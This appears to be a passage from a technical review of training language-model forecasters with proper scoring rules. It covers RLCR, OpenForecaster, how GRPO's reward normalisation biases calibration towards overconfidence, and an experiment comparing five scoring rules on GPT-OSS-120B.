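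*Beyond Binary Rewards* also got mixed results with the log score. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to guess the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with confidence 0. When trained with the Brier reward, it guessed right 34.4% of the time, but when trained with the log reward, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. The log reward didn't cause this collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier reward. The paper suggests that the outcome depends on the data and model size.

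Developers who want to use the log score can reduce its weight. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19. With that weight, the answer more likely to be correct earns a higher expected reward whenever its chance of being correct is above about 0.5%. They found accuracy comparable to that of training on correctness alone.

### RLCR on facts and mathematics

The main RLCR experiments used questions with known answers, not forecasts. *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs missing, and separately on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence. The table compares it with the same model trained on correctness only:

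| Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other data sets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Five other data sets, after mathematics training | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The 0.9-point loss on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error of about 3 points. Two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, also stayed within a point of their original accuracy on HotpotQA, though Qwen3-8B's ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

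A model that reported 62% confidence in every answer would have an ECE at least as low as RLCR's, but its Brier score would be 0.235. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, a skill score of roughly 11% relative to that constant forecast, so its confidence carries some information about which answers are right. Given one right and one wrong answer, RLCR's confidence ranks them correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50%, the chance rate, after correctness-only training.

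Most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from the reward, not from the instruction to analyse uncertainty. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

A separate classifier can rival RLCR. The researchers trained a second 7-billion-weight model to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. This classifier had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, and on mathematics it had a better Brier score than plain RLCR (0.15 against 0.17). After HotpotQA training, RLCR had the better Brier score on unfamiliar data sets (0.21 against 0.27). RLCR also needs only one model.

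Calibration on unfamiliar questions remains poor in absolute terms. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model was right 91% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.09, because it usually reports near-certainty and the test was easy.

### OpenForecaster

Chandak and colleagues applied the idea to future events with OpenForecaster, which they trained from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They derived their scoring rule differently, from Brier's original formula for several outcomes. The model assigns probability q to one answer, and they assume it assigns zero to every other. The penalty is then (1 − q)² for a right answer. For a wrong answer, it is q² for the answer given, plus 1 because the true answer got no probability. Reversing the signs and adding 1 to both gives scores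 of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

This score is the same as the RLCR reward. An answer reported at 0% gets 0, and an answer reported at 100% gets +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The paper calls it a Brier score, but higher is better and the scale runs from −1 to 1, so readers can't compare it directly with ordinary Brier scores. The average score equals accuracy minus the ordinary Brier score of the stated confidence. On HotpotQA, RLCR would get about 0.41 and the correctness-only model about 0.26.

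The training questions came from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, and another removed those that were ambiguous or that the article didn't settle. Over 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, so the second model rewrote them, and a text search discarded any that still contained it. After further filtering, 52,183 of about 745,000 questions remained. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

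The model also received up to five news excerpts published at least a month before the question's resolution date. A smaller language model checked whether the forecasting model's answers matched the true ones. The final training run included 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus, for which the reward was the ordinary negative Brier score.

The researchers compared three rewards for the open-ended questions, using 207 validation questions from July 2025:

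- **Correctness only** led to a negative average on the adapted Brier score, worse than reporting 0% every time.
- **The RLCR reward** improved both accuracy and the adapted score, but it raised accuracy less than the third reward did. The model answered "Unknown" with a probability near 0 in about 40% of samples.
- **The RLCR reward plus another point for a right answer** gave the highest accuracy and matched the RLCR reward on the adapted score. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples.

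The researchers used the third reward for the final model. On 302 held-out questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster was right 33% of the time. Its adapted score beat that of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 15 times its size, though several larger models were more accurate. On 86 questions from an outside benchmark, FutureX, it had the highest accuracy of the models tested. These tests were small, covered past events and compared OpenForecaster with models from 2025. However, the researchers drew the test questions from different news outlets than the training questions and didn't look at the test results until the end.

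The paper also tests whether the model's probabilities for long-term questions are consistent with one another. Its main text reports a 44% improvement on one measure of this, but the total in its detailed results shows 15%. Consistency between an event and its negation got worse.

### Why hard questions give a weak incentive

The many "Unknown" answers are compatible with the theorem, which establishes which answer is best but not by how much. Under the RLCR reward, any honest guess with a chance above zero of being right beats giving up, but the advantage is tiny when that chance is small. The expected reward is p², and its slope, 2p, is close to zero when p is small. Finding a better answer that raises the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, while going from 50% to 55% adds 0.0525, seven times as much.

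Chandak and colleagues suggest that this discourages exploration. A right answer reported at 5% receives only 0.0975, so even a lucky guess has little influence on training. With the extra point for a right answer, it receives 1.0975. The expected reward for an honest report becomes p + p², with slope 1 + 2p, and improving p from 5% to 10% now increases the expected reward by 0.0575. Honest reporting is still optimal because the extra point doesn't depend on q.

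Overconfidence may add to the problem. The expected RLCR reward, 2pq − q², is negative whenever q is more than twice p. A model that has a 5% chance of being right but reports 15% would do better to say "Unknown" at 0%, and early in training many reports are at least this overconfident. With the extra point, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a positive expected reward at any reported probability up to about 28%.

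Some of the results from Tan and colleagues also fit this explanation. One of their rewards satisfies both conditions of the theorem, but its slope is only about half that of RLCR when p is small. Training with it gave 29% accuracy on hard DeepMath problems, compared with 40% for RLCR. On the other data sets, accuracy was at most about two points lower, so a weak slope doesn't always do much harm.

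A model can also raise its reward on a hard question by lowering its probability, without finding a better answer. Chandak and colleagues tracked a model's answers during training to a question about which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. The correct answer was India. The untrained model gave South Korea a probability of 85% and scored −0.72. Midway through training it gave the same answer at 60% and scored −0.36. Later its reasoning favoured China, its probability fell to 30%, and it scored −0.09.

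### One answer out of many

*RL-ARC* (October 2026) uses the combined reward together with confidence that the model states during its reasoning. But a single answer with a single probability leaves out much of what a forecaster might know. For example, a 40% probability for one candidate doesn't show whether the other 60% belongs to one rival or is split among twenty. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on RLCR to train models to reason about a distribution of answers instead.

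Scoring one answer at a time also allows a model to give confidences that contradict each other. *Beyond Binary Rewards* sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. The total should be no more than 100%, because only one answer can be right. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar data sets, they often exceeded 100%, but by less than the correctness-only model's totals.

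## How training can keep or distort the incentive to report honestly

A strictly proper scoring rule determines which report is best, but a trained model may not learn to give that report. Training changes the model's weights in many small steps, using a limited set of past questions, and the model may be unable to represent the ideal forecaster. Training algorithms also rescale the rewards, and one common way of rescaling them creates an incentive for overconfidence.

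### What supervised training guarantees

In supervised training, the model outputs a probability directly, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to lower a loss, such as the Brier score or the log loss, on examples with known outcomes. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that training on a proper loss doesn't always produce calibrated forecasts, though many practitioners believe it does. They cite the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, which claims that logistic regression is well calibrated because it directly optimises the log loss.

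Logistic regression turns a measurement x into a probability by making the log odds a straight-line function of x. In the counterexample, half the cases are "no", with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are "yes", with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Every case below −1 is a certain "no", every case above 1 is a certain "yes", and every case in between has a 50% chance of being "yes". A straight line can't be flat in the middle and steep at both ends. The line with the lowest log loss gives forecasts that climb from about 19% at x = −1 to about 81% at x = 1, so events forecast at 25% happen half the time. Logistic regression could produce a constant forecast of 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated, but that forecast has a higher log loss.

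Anyone with this record could improve the forecasts without looking at x, by moving every forecast between 19% and 81% towards 50%. Błasiok and colleagues base their general condition on this observation. They use "post-processing" to mean any fixed rule for relabelling forecasts, such as changing every 95% forecast to 80%. Under any strictly proper loss, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such rule would lower its expected loss. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be far from the best possible one.

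A neural network is unlikely to pass this test against every conceivable rule, including rules that treat 70.1% and 70.2% completely differently. The main theorem therefore considers only smooth rules, in which the adjustments to two forecasts differ by no more than the forecasts themselves. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in the expected Brier score that any smooth rule can achieve. The theorem compares it with the smooth calibration error, which does without the bins of ECE:

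Smooth calibration error = the largest possible average of (y − q) × η(q)

Here y is the outcome, q is the forecast, and η is any function with values between −1 and 1 that is smooth in the same sense. It works like the sceptic's stakes in defensive forecasting, with positive values where forecasts have been too low and negative values where they have been too high. If e is the smooth calibration error, the theorem states that:

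e² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2e

Forecaster C, the overconfident one in the earlier example of 100 questions, has a smooth calibration error of 0.059. The theorem implies that C's gap is between 0.003 and 0.118. The actual gap is 0.011, which equals C's reliability term.

Adding an adjustment η to the forecast q changes the squared error from (y − q)² to (y − q)² − 2(y − q)η + η². The middle term can lower the average loss by at most 2e, where e is the smooth calibration error, and the last term never lowers it, so the gain is at most 2e. The lower limit comes from multiplying the η that attains the smooth calibration error by e. With this smaller adjustment, the middle term lowers the average loss by 2e² and the last term adds at most e², so the gain is at least e².

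Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result for the log loss, with smooth adjustments to the log odds instead of the probability. Adjusting the probability itself wouldn't work because the log loss has no upper limit, so the possible improvement can be arbitrarily large compared with the calibration error.

These results suggest why large neural networks are often calibrated. A smooth adjustment is a simple function that a network could compute with a few extra layers. If a network has been trained until no easy improvements remain, such an adjustment shouldn't lower its loss much, so its calibration error must be small. Logistic regression can't make this adjustment, because its log odds must be linear in its inputs. The argument can be made rigorous if training finds the model with the lowest sum of expected Brier score and λ times a measure of complexity, and if smooth adjustments never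 add more than 1 to the complexity. The smooth calibration error is then at most √λ, or 0.01 if λ is 0.0001.

The argument has gaps, however. Nobody has proved that the usual training algorithms reach a point where no smooth adjustment can lower the loss, and Błasiok and colleagues present this step as a heuristic. The theorem also concerns the expected loss on new cases, while training lowers the loss on the training examples. Older image classifiers fitted small data sets almost perfectly but were badly calibrated on new images. The two losses are nearly the same when a model learns from an enormous amount of text and sees most of it once, but data sets of resolved forecasting questions are small. *AlphaBet*, for example, trained its forecaster on 1,028 events. Finally, the condition concerns only calibration. A base-rate predictor satisfies it because its forecast is always the same number,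 and no adjustment based on that number alone can improve on the base rate.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the argument to language models. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They expected base models, which have learned only to predict text, to be calibrated in this sense when it is easy to predict from the question alone how often the model will give each answer. In that case, training could correct overconfidence by slightly changing the probabilities of the first words.

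Tests on four data sets, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion weights, supported the prediction for base models that answered in a word or a sentence, though only one of the theory's three steps has a complete proof. Calibration became unreliable after instruction-tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and when the model wrote a chain of thought. The chain-of-thought result makes sense because the answer then depends on reasoning that the model hasn't yet written. Most AI forecasters are instruction-tuned models that reason before answering, so their developers can't count on them to keep the calibration they had after their original training.

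### How GRPO uses a reward

A model that outputs a probability directly doesn't need reinforcement learning. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe a small model that routes court communications to the right office and gives probabilities without writing any text. They train it directly on proper scores, which they say leads to the same optimum as reinforcement learning but without its random variation. When a model reasons in words first, its forecast depends on randomly sampled text, and the training algorithm can't backpropagate the loss through the sampling. It has to sample several texts and reinforce the ones that score well.

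In its standard form, GRPO, the algorithm that compares rollouts on the same question, does this in five steps:

1. Sample a group of G rollouts for one question.
2. Score each rollout's forecast once the outcome is known.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
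5. Change the weights so that every piece of text in a rollout becomes more likely if the rollout's result is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

The number that comes out of step 4 is called the advantage. In the earlier example about a central bank, four rollouts gave a rate cut probabilities of 20%, 45%, 60% and 85%. With the negative Brier score as the reward, these are the advantages for both possible outcomes, with and without the division:

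| Report | Cut, mean subtracted | Cut, also divided | No cut, mean subtracted | No cut, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.36 | −1.56 | +0.29 | +1.15 |
| 45% | −0.02 | −0.09 | +0.13 | +0.51 |
| 60% | +0.12 | +0.53 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| 85% | +0.26 | +1.13 | −0.39 | −1.55 |

The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.23 if the bank cuts rates and 0.25 if it doesn't. Dividing by this standard deviation multiplies the advantages by about 4.4 after a cut and about 4.0 otherwise, so a cut counts roughly 10% more than it should.

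Dividing makes the updates similar in size across questions, whether the rewards within a group differ a little or a lot. This doesn't change the best answer to a mathematics problem, because the problem has only one correct answer and the division multiplies all its advantages by the same positive number. But a forecasting question could have gone either way, and the best report depends on how heavily training weighs "yes" outcomes against "no" outcomes.

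### Subtracting the mean

Each past question has only one outcome, so the trade-off between "yes" and "no" takes place across questions with similar evidence. Suppose that a share p of them resolve "yes". Let r₁(q) and r₀(q) be the rewards for reporting q when the answer is "yes" and "no", and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average rewards of the model's current reports under each outcome. After subtraction of the mean, a report of q has an average advantage of:

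p(r₁(q) − μ₁) + (1 − p)(r₀(q) − μ₀)

This is the expected score of q minus an amount that doesn't depend on q. Subtracting the same amount from every report's expected score doesn't change how the reports rank, so under a strictly proper rule the honest report still has the highest average advantage.

The group's mean includes the rollout's own reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this multiplies the average advantage by (G − 1)/G, which is 0.75 for a group of four. Every advantage shrinks by the same factor, so training takes smaller steps in the same direction. Two other common algorithms avoid this shrinkage. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each rollout with the mean of the others, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to estimate the expected reward and subtracts that estimate.

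### Dividing by the standard deviation

Let σ₁ be the typical standard deviation of a group's rewards when the answer is "yes" and σ₀ the one when it is "no". With the division, the average advantage of reporting q is approximately:

(p/σ₁)(r₁(q) − μ₁) + ((1 − p)/σ₀)(r₀(q) − μ₀)

This has the same form as before, but p/σ₁ has replaced p, and (1 − p)/σ₀ has replaced 1 − p. Training therefore rewards the model as if the probability of "yes" were:

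(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

Suppose the true probability is 70%, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 when the answer is "yes" and 0.2 when it is "no". The weight on "yes" is 0.7/0.1, or 7, and the weight on "no" is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. The effective target is 7/(7 + 1.5), or about 82%. Training would push a model that honestly reported 70% up to 82%, even though the scoring rule is strictly proper. The target stays at 70% only if the two standard deviations are equal.

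Suppose two rollouts report 70% and 90%, and the true probability is 70%. If the answer is "yes", their Brier rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, and subtracting the mean gives the 90% report an advantage of +0.04. If the answer is "no", the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81, and its advantage is −0.16. The 90% report's average advantage is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16, or −0.02, so training correctly discourages it.

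Dividing by the standard deviation turns every advantage into +1 or −1, because two numbers always lie exactly one standard deviation from their mean. The 90% report now gets +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.4. The division removes the large loss that a proper rule imposes on a confident mistake, and the advantage depends only on which report was closer to the outcome. A report of 99% would beat one of 90% in the same way. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes that with two rollouts the division keeps only the sign of the difference in rewards. In that paper's setting, which rewards diverse answers instead of forecasts, the division shifted the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and a trained model with 9 billion weights ended up within 0.01 of the predicted values.

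Larger groups retain more information about the size of the rewards, but the distortion grows as the model's reports become more alike. When all the reports lie close to some probability q, a small change in the report alters the "yes" reward in proportion to 1 − q and the "no" reward in proportion to q. This holds for any smooth strictly proper rule, and it is the same ratio as between the avoidable losses from a missed flood and from a false alarm. The standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀ are then also in the ratio 1 − q to q. Substituting this into the formula for the target gives a simple result, where the odds of a probability are p/(1 − p):

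odds of the target = odds of the true probability × odds of the current forecast

If the true probability is 70% and the reports cluster around 50%, the odds of the current forecast are 1 and the target is the correct 70%. Once the reports reach 70%, the target moves to 84%, and as the reports follow it, it moves to 93% and then 97%. For any true probability above 50%, the target is higher than the current forecast, so training stops only at the highest number the model can give. If the true probability is below 50%, training drives forecasts to the lowest number the model can give.

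This calculation assumes large groups and tightly clustered reports. Bereket and Leskovec simulated broader distributions of reports for a true probability of 70% under the log score. The division caused almost no distortion when the model's reports were spread evenly between 1% and 99%. It overstated the advantage of overconfident reports when the model's reports were concentrated around 70%, and overstated it even more when they were concentrated near 100%. The same pattern appeared with the Brier score.

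### Experiments on the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, each with its own chance of "yes", and trained a minimal model that could only choose a number from 1% to 99% for each category. They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether reducing the activity of a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in human cells. The answers came from laboratory experiments on about 2,000 genes, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, and the test used genes that the model hadn't seen in training. All the runs used the log score as the reward. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a "yes" case gets a higher forecast than a "no" case, with ties counted as half:

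| Algorithm | Artificial: ECE | Artificial: ranking | Artificial: accuracy | Genes: ECE | Genes: ranking | Genes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the artificial data, the model trained with standard GRPO forecast 99% for every category with a true chance above 50% and 1% for every category below. The true chances were drawn evenly from 0% to 100%, so those above 50% averaged about 75%, 24 points below the forecast. This gap matches the expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.239.

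Accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who tracked nothing else would have concluded that all four algorithms worked equally well. Ranking got somewhat worse because categories with a 55% chance and a 95% chance received the same forecast.

The comparison on the gene data slightly disadvantages standard GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the other three versions at the point where they did best on validation data, which was late in training. They evaluated standard GRPO at the same point to see which predictions it converges to, although its validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. A developer who stopped training when that reward peaked would have got a less overconfident model, but would have had to give up the rest of the training.

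The results from the three other versions are encouraging about the incentive itself. These versions were still well calibrated on unseen genes after about 15 passes through the training data, which could easily have led the model to memorise outcomes.

### Questions with several outcomes

*AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. It proves that subtracting the mean preserves the direction of the average update under any strictly proper score, for groups of any size. When the rewards are also divided by their standard deviation (plus the tiny constant) and the group is very large, the effective target for each outcome is its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome (plus the same constant), rescaled so that the targets add up to 1.

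With two outcomes, the target becomes more extreme than the true probability once the reports cluster on the correct side of 50%. With more outcomes, the effect depends on how the standard deviations are arranged. Suppose the true probabilities of a rate cut, a hold and a rise are 50%, 30% and 20%. Three invented sets of standard deviations give very different targets:

| Standard deviations (cut, hold, rise) | Target for cut | Target for hold | Target for rise |
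|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 | 29% | 53% | 18% |

The first set sharpens the forecast, the second flattens it completely, and the third gives the wrong outcome the highest probability. *AlphaBet* proves that the forecast always sharpens when more probable outcomes have smaller standard deviations, as in the first row.

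The proposition describes a single update for a model with fixed evidence. The standard deviations change as the model changes, so the wrong target also changes during training. In the full system, rollouts on the same question may run different searches and find different articles, which the proof doesn't cover. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the distortion matters in practice.

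*AlphaBet* trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion weights, with and without the division, and did so for both the Brier score and the log score. Everything else was the same within each pair. These are the results on 3,188 forecasts after 39 training steps, using Brier's original scale from 0 to 2:

| Training reward | Brier score, divided | Brier score, not divided | Log score, divided | Log score, not divided |
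|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | −2.005 | −1.515 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | −2.127 | −1.542 |

The division made both scores worse, whichever one was the reward. The model trained on the log score with the division did worse than the untrained model, which scored 0.731, and slightly worse than giving every option the same probability, which scored 0.771.

Unreadable forecasts, which received the worst possible score, explain part of the difference under the Brier reward. There were 121 with the division and three without it. By a rough calculation, the readable forecasts alone averaged about 0.71 with the division and 0.67 without it, so the unreadable ones account for about half of the gap. Under the log reward, unreadable forecasts were rare in both versions and explain almost none of the gap. When *AlphaBet* compared only the forecasts that were readable in both versions,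 the differences in the proper scores remained statistically significant.

Accuracy on those forecasts didn't differ significantly between the versions. Murphy's decomposition showed that the division mainly worsened reliability, not resolution. The models trained with it separated likely outcomes from unlikely ones about as well, but they gave much more extreme probabilities. Recalibration could in principle repair much of this damage afterwards, but leaving out the division is simpler.

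Several developers of AI forecasters already leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* used a variant called Dr. GRPO, whose designers had dropped the division because they thought it biased training according to question difficulty. The paper adds that, in forecasting, the division would make the size of the learning signal depend on which forecasts are in the group, instead of on the scoring rule alone.

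### Limits on updates and penalties for bad output

GRPO and PPO often update the model several times on the same batch of rollouts. To keep these updates stable, they use clipping, which stops reinforcing a piece of text once its probability has changed by more than a set proportion. In principle, clipping also biases the average update. Bereket and Leskovec tested it on the artificial data with ten updates per batch, using both a normal limit and an extremely tight one. Without the division, ECE never exceeded 0.008, so clipping seems harmless for calibration.

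Trainers also have to assign a reward to rollouts that contain no readable forecast. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* gives these −1 under the Brier score and −8 under the log score, where the worst valid forecast gets about −6.9. Because no valid forecast scores lower than an invalid one, a model can't gain by refusing to answer. *AlphaBet* subtracts points for faults such as probabilities that don't add up to roughly 100%. It proves that this penalty doesn't change which forecaster scores best, provided that some model can both forecast optimally and follow the format.

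These penalties can still affect how training proceeds. Suppose seven of eight rollouts get a log reward of about −0.5 and the eighth is invalid. The mean falls to −1.44, and each valid rollout gets an advantage of about +0.94, far more than the 0.15 that separates a correct 70% forecast from a correct 60% one. Under the Brier score, with seven rewards of −0.17 and one of −1, the valid rollouts get only about +0.10. The added advantage is the same for all valid forecasts in the group, so it doesn't favour any particular probability, but it can outweigh the differences between them for that question. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* acknowledges that its penalties weigh unevenly across scoring rules but predicts little effect, since at most 0.27% of any model's test outputs were unreadable.

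### Penalties for leaving the reference model

Many training runs subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs. It helps keep the model's writing from degenerating, but it also means that the best report no longer depends only on the scoring rule. The expected reward minus the penalty is highest when the model gives each report with a probability proportional to the reference model's probability of giving it times e^(expected reward/β).

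Suppose the evidence supports 70%, but the reference model's reports are centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Under the Brier score, the compromise is centred on about 69% if the penalty coefficient β is 0.001, 66% if it is 0.005 and 56% if it is 0.05. A small coefficient therefore does little harm, while a large one can hold forecasts close to where they started. Bereket and Leskovec used 0.001 in the gene experiment, and all the versions without the division had an ECE of 0.04 or less. *AlphaBet* and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* used no penalty of this kind, the latter specifically to preserve the scoring rule's incentive.

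### Floors under the log score

Different ways of limiting the log score's penalty have different effects on honest reporting. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* restricts the reported probability, which only makes all reports beyond the limit score the same. *AlphaBet* sets a minimum of 0.1% on the probability given to the actual outcome and leaves high probabilities unchanged. A report of 100% therefore receives no penalty when it is right and a penalty of at most 6.9 when it is wrong.

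*AlphaBet* proves that this version isn't proper. A forecaster who believes 99.95% does better by reporting 100%, because both reports get the same penalty if wrong, but 100% scores slightly higher if right. For a yes/no question, reporting 100% beats the honest report whenever the chance of being wrong is below about 0.27%, which is a little above the floor. The expected gain is never more than about 0.001, so it hardly affects an average score. But the forecaster no longer has any reason to distinguish a 0.2% chance of a reactor accident from no chance, and sensitivity to such small probabilities is a main reason for choosing the log score.

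## How the choice of rule changes the trained forecaster

Every strictly proper scoring rule gives its best expected score to the same report, the true probability. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model and an algorithm that always reached the optimum, a developer could train on any of these rules and get the same forecaster. Real training runs use a few thousand questions and a few hundred updates, so the trained model still makes errors, and the choice of rule can affect which ones.

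### Why rules with the same best report can train different models

Suppose a model's rollouts on one question all give probabilities close to q. Under any smooth proper rule, the reward changes with the report at this rate, where y is the outcome (1 or 0) and w(q) is the weight that the rule gives to decision thresholds near q:

Slope of the reward = w(q) × (y − q)

Changing the rule changes w(q), which multiplies the slope by the same factor whether the outcome is "yes" or "no". On average, training on a question therefore still pushes its forecast towards the true probability, but the question's weight relative to others changes. This is roughly equivalent to adding copies of some questions to the training set and removing others. The weighting matters because the model can't adjust each forecast separately. All its forecasts come from the same network, so an update that improves one can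 worsen another.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compared five rules: the log, Brier and spherical scores, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). The last two belong to the beta family, which Buja and colleagues introduced. Its weight w(q) is proportional to q^(α−1) × (1 − q)^(β−1), and the designer chooses α and β to place the weight. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score. Beta(2,8) has 98% of its weight below 50% and peaks at 12.5%, while Beta(8,8) has 90% of its weight between 30% and 70%. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²). Like Beta(8,8), it has the most weight at 50%, but only 2.8 times as much as at 0% or 100%.

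The formulas give the following extra reward for the higher of two reports when the event happens:

| Rule | Reporting 10% instead of 2% | Reporting 54% instead of 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.61 | 0.16 |
| Brier | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Spherical | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00003 | 0.12 |

Under the log score, the unlikely event produces a difference ten times as large as the coin toss does. This discourages overconfidence about small probabilities, but it also makes training depend more on a few surprises, and so on luck, since each question has only eight rollouts and one outcome. Under Beta(8,8), reports of 2% and 10% earn almost the same reward, so training can barely improve forecasts in that range.

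Such differences also appear outside forecasting. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024), translation and summarisation models trained from scratch on the log, Brier or spherical score learned at noticeably different rates. The log score produced larger updates early on, which may speed up learning. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares the usual log loss with another strictly proper rule for training classifiers. The two gave equivalent results on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, but the other rule generally led to lower accuracy and worse probabilities.

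### The five-rule experiment

Benjamin Turtel and two colleagues at Lightning Rod Labs, which trains AI forecasters, ran the five-rule experiment with INSEAD statistician Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on superforecasters. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes/no questions and tested it on another 965. The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026 and were about outcomes 7 to 90 days ahead. One was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The model received summaries of news articles published before the forecast date.

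Each run had 200 training steps, with a batch size of 32 and eight rollouts per question. If a batch means 32 questions, a run covered 6,400 questions, slightly less than one pass through the training set. Only the reward differed between runs. The researchers then sampled five forecasts for every test question and scored all 4,825:

| Training reward | Log score | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Average output (tokens) |
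|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained model) | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking measure from the gene experiment, is the chance that a "yes" question gets a higher forecast than a "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5, and changing the forecasts without changing their order doesn't affect it. Tokens are the short fragments of text that language models read and write.

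Training on each of the five rules lowered the model's Brier score. The reduction was 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031) for the model trained on the Brier score itself and 0.013 (0.001 to 0.026) for the model trained on Beta(8,8). The four models trained on rules other than Beta(8,8) have Brier scores within 0.0032 of one another. They differ more in ECE, but a constant forecast of 27% would have a lower ECE than any of them.

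The researchers also scored each model under all five rules. The log-trained model did best on the log score and Beta(2,8), and the Brier-trained model did best on the remaining rules. The other three models were each beaten on the rule they were trained on, and the Beta(8,8) model came last on its own rule. Training a model on the rule it will be scored by therefore doesn't necessarily give the best score on that rule.

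Beta(8,8) probably did badly because it puts little weight on probabilities well below 30%, so it hardly distinguishes one report from another there. Many good forecasts fall in that range, since only 27% of the training questions resolved "yes".

The differences in output length are harder to explain. The rewards depended only on the final probability (apart from a penalty for unreadable answers), so none of them directly favoured longer or shorter reasoning. Yet the Beta(8,8) model wrote over seven times as much as the spherical one and forecast worse. The Brier-trained model wrote more than twice as much as the log-trained one for about the same accuracy. Length may have drifted by chance, since each figure comes from a single run. Longer outputs cost more to produce, and they complicate the comparison because models that wrote more during training used more computation over the same number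 of steps.

### Bias, information and noise

The researchers used a second decomposition of the Brier score, called the BIN model, to look for differences behind the similar totals. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues developed it for human forecasters in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021). They illustrate its terms with a game in which a forecaster gives the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%.

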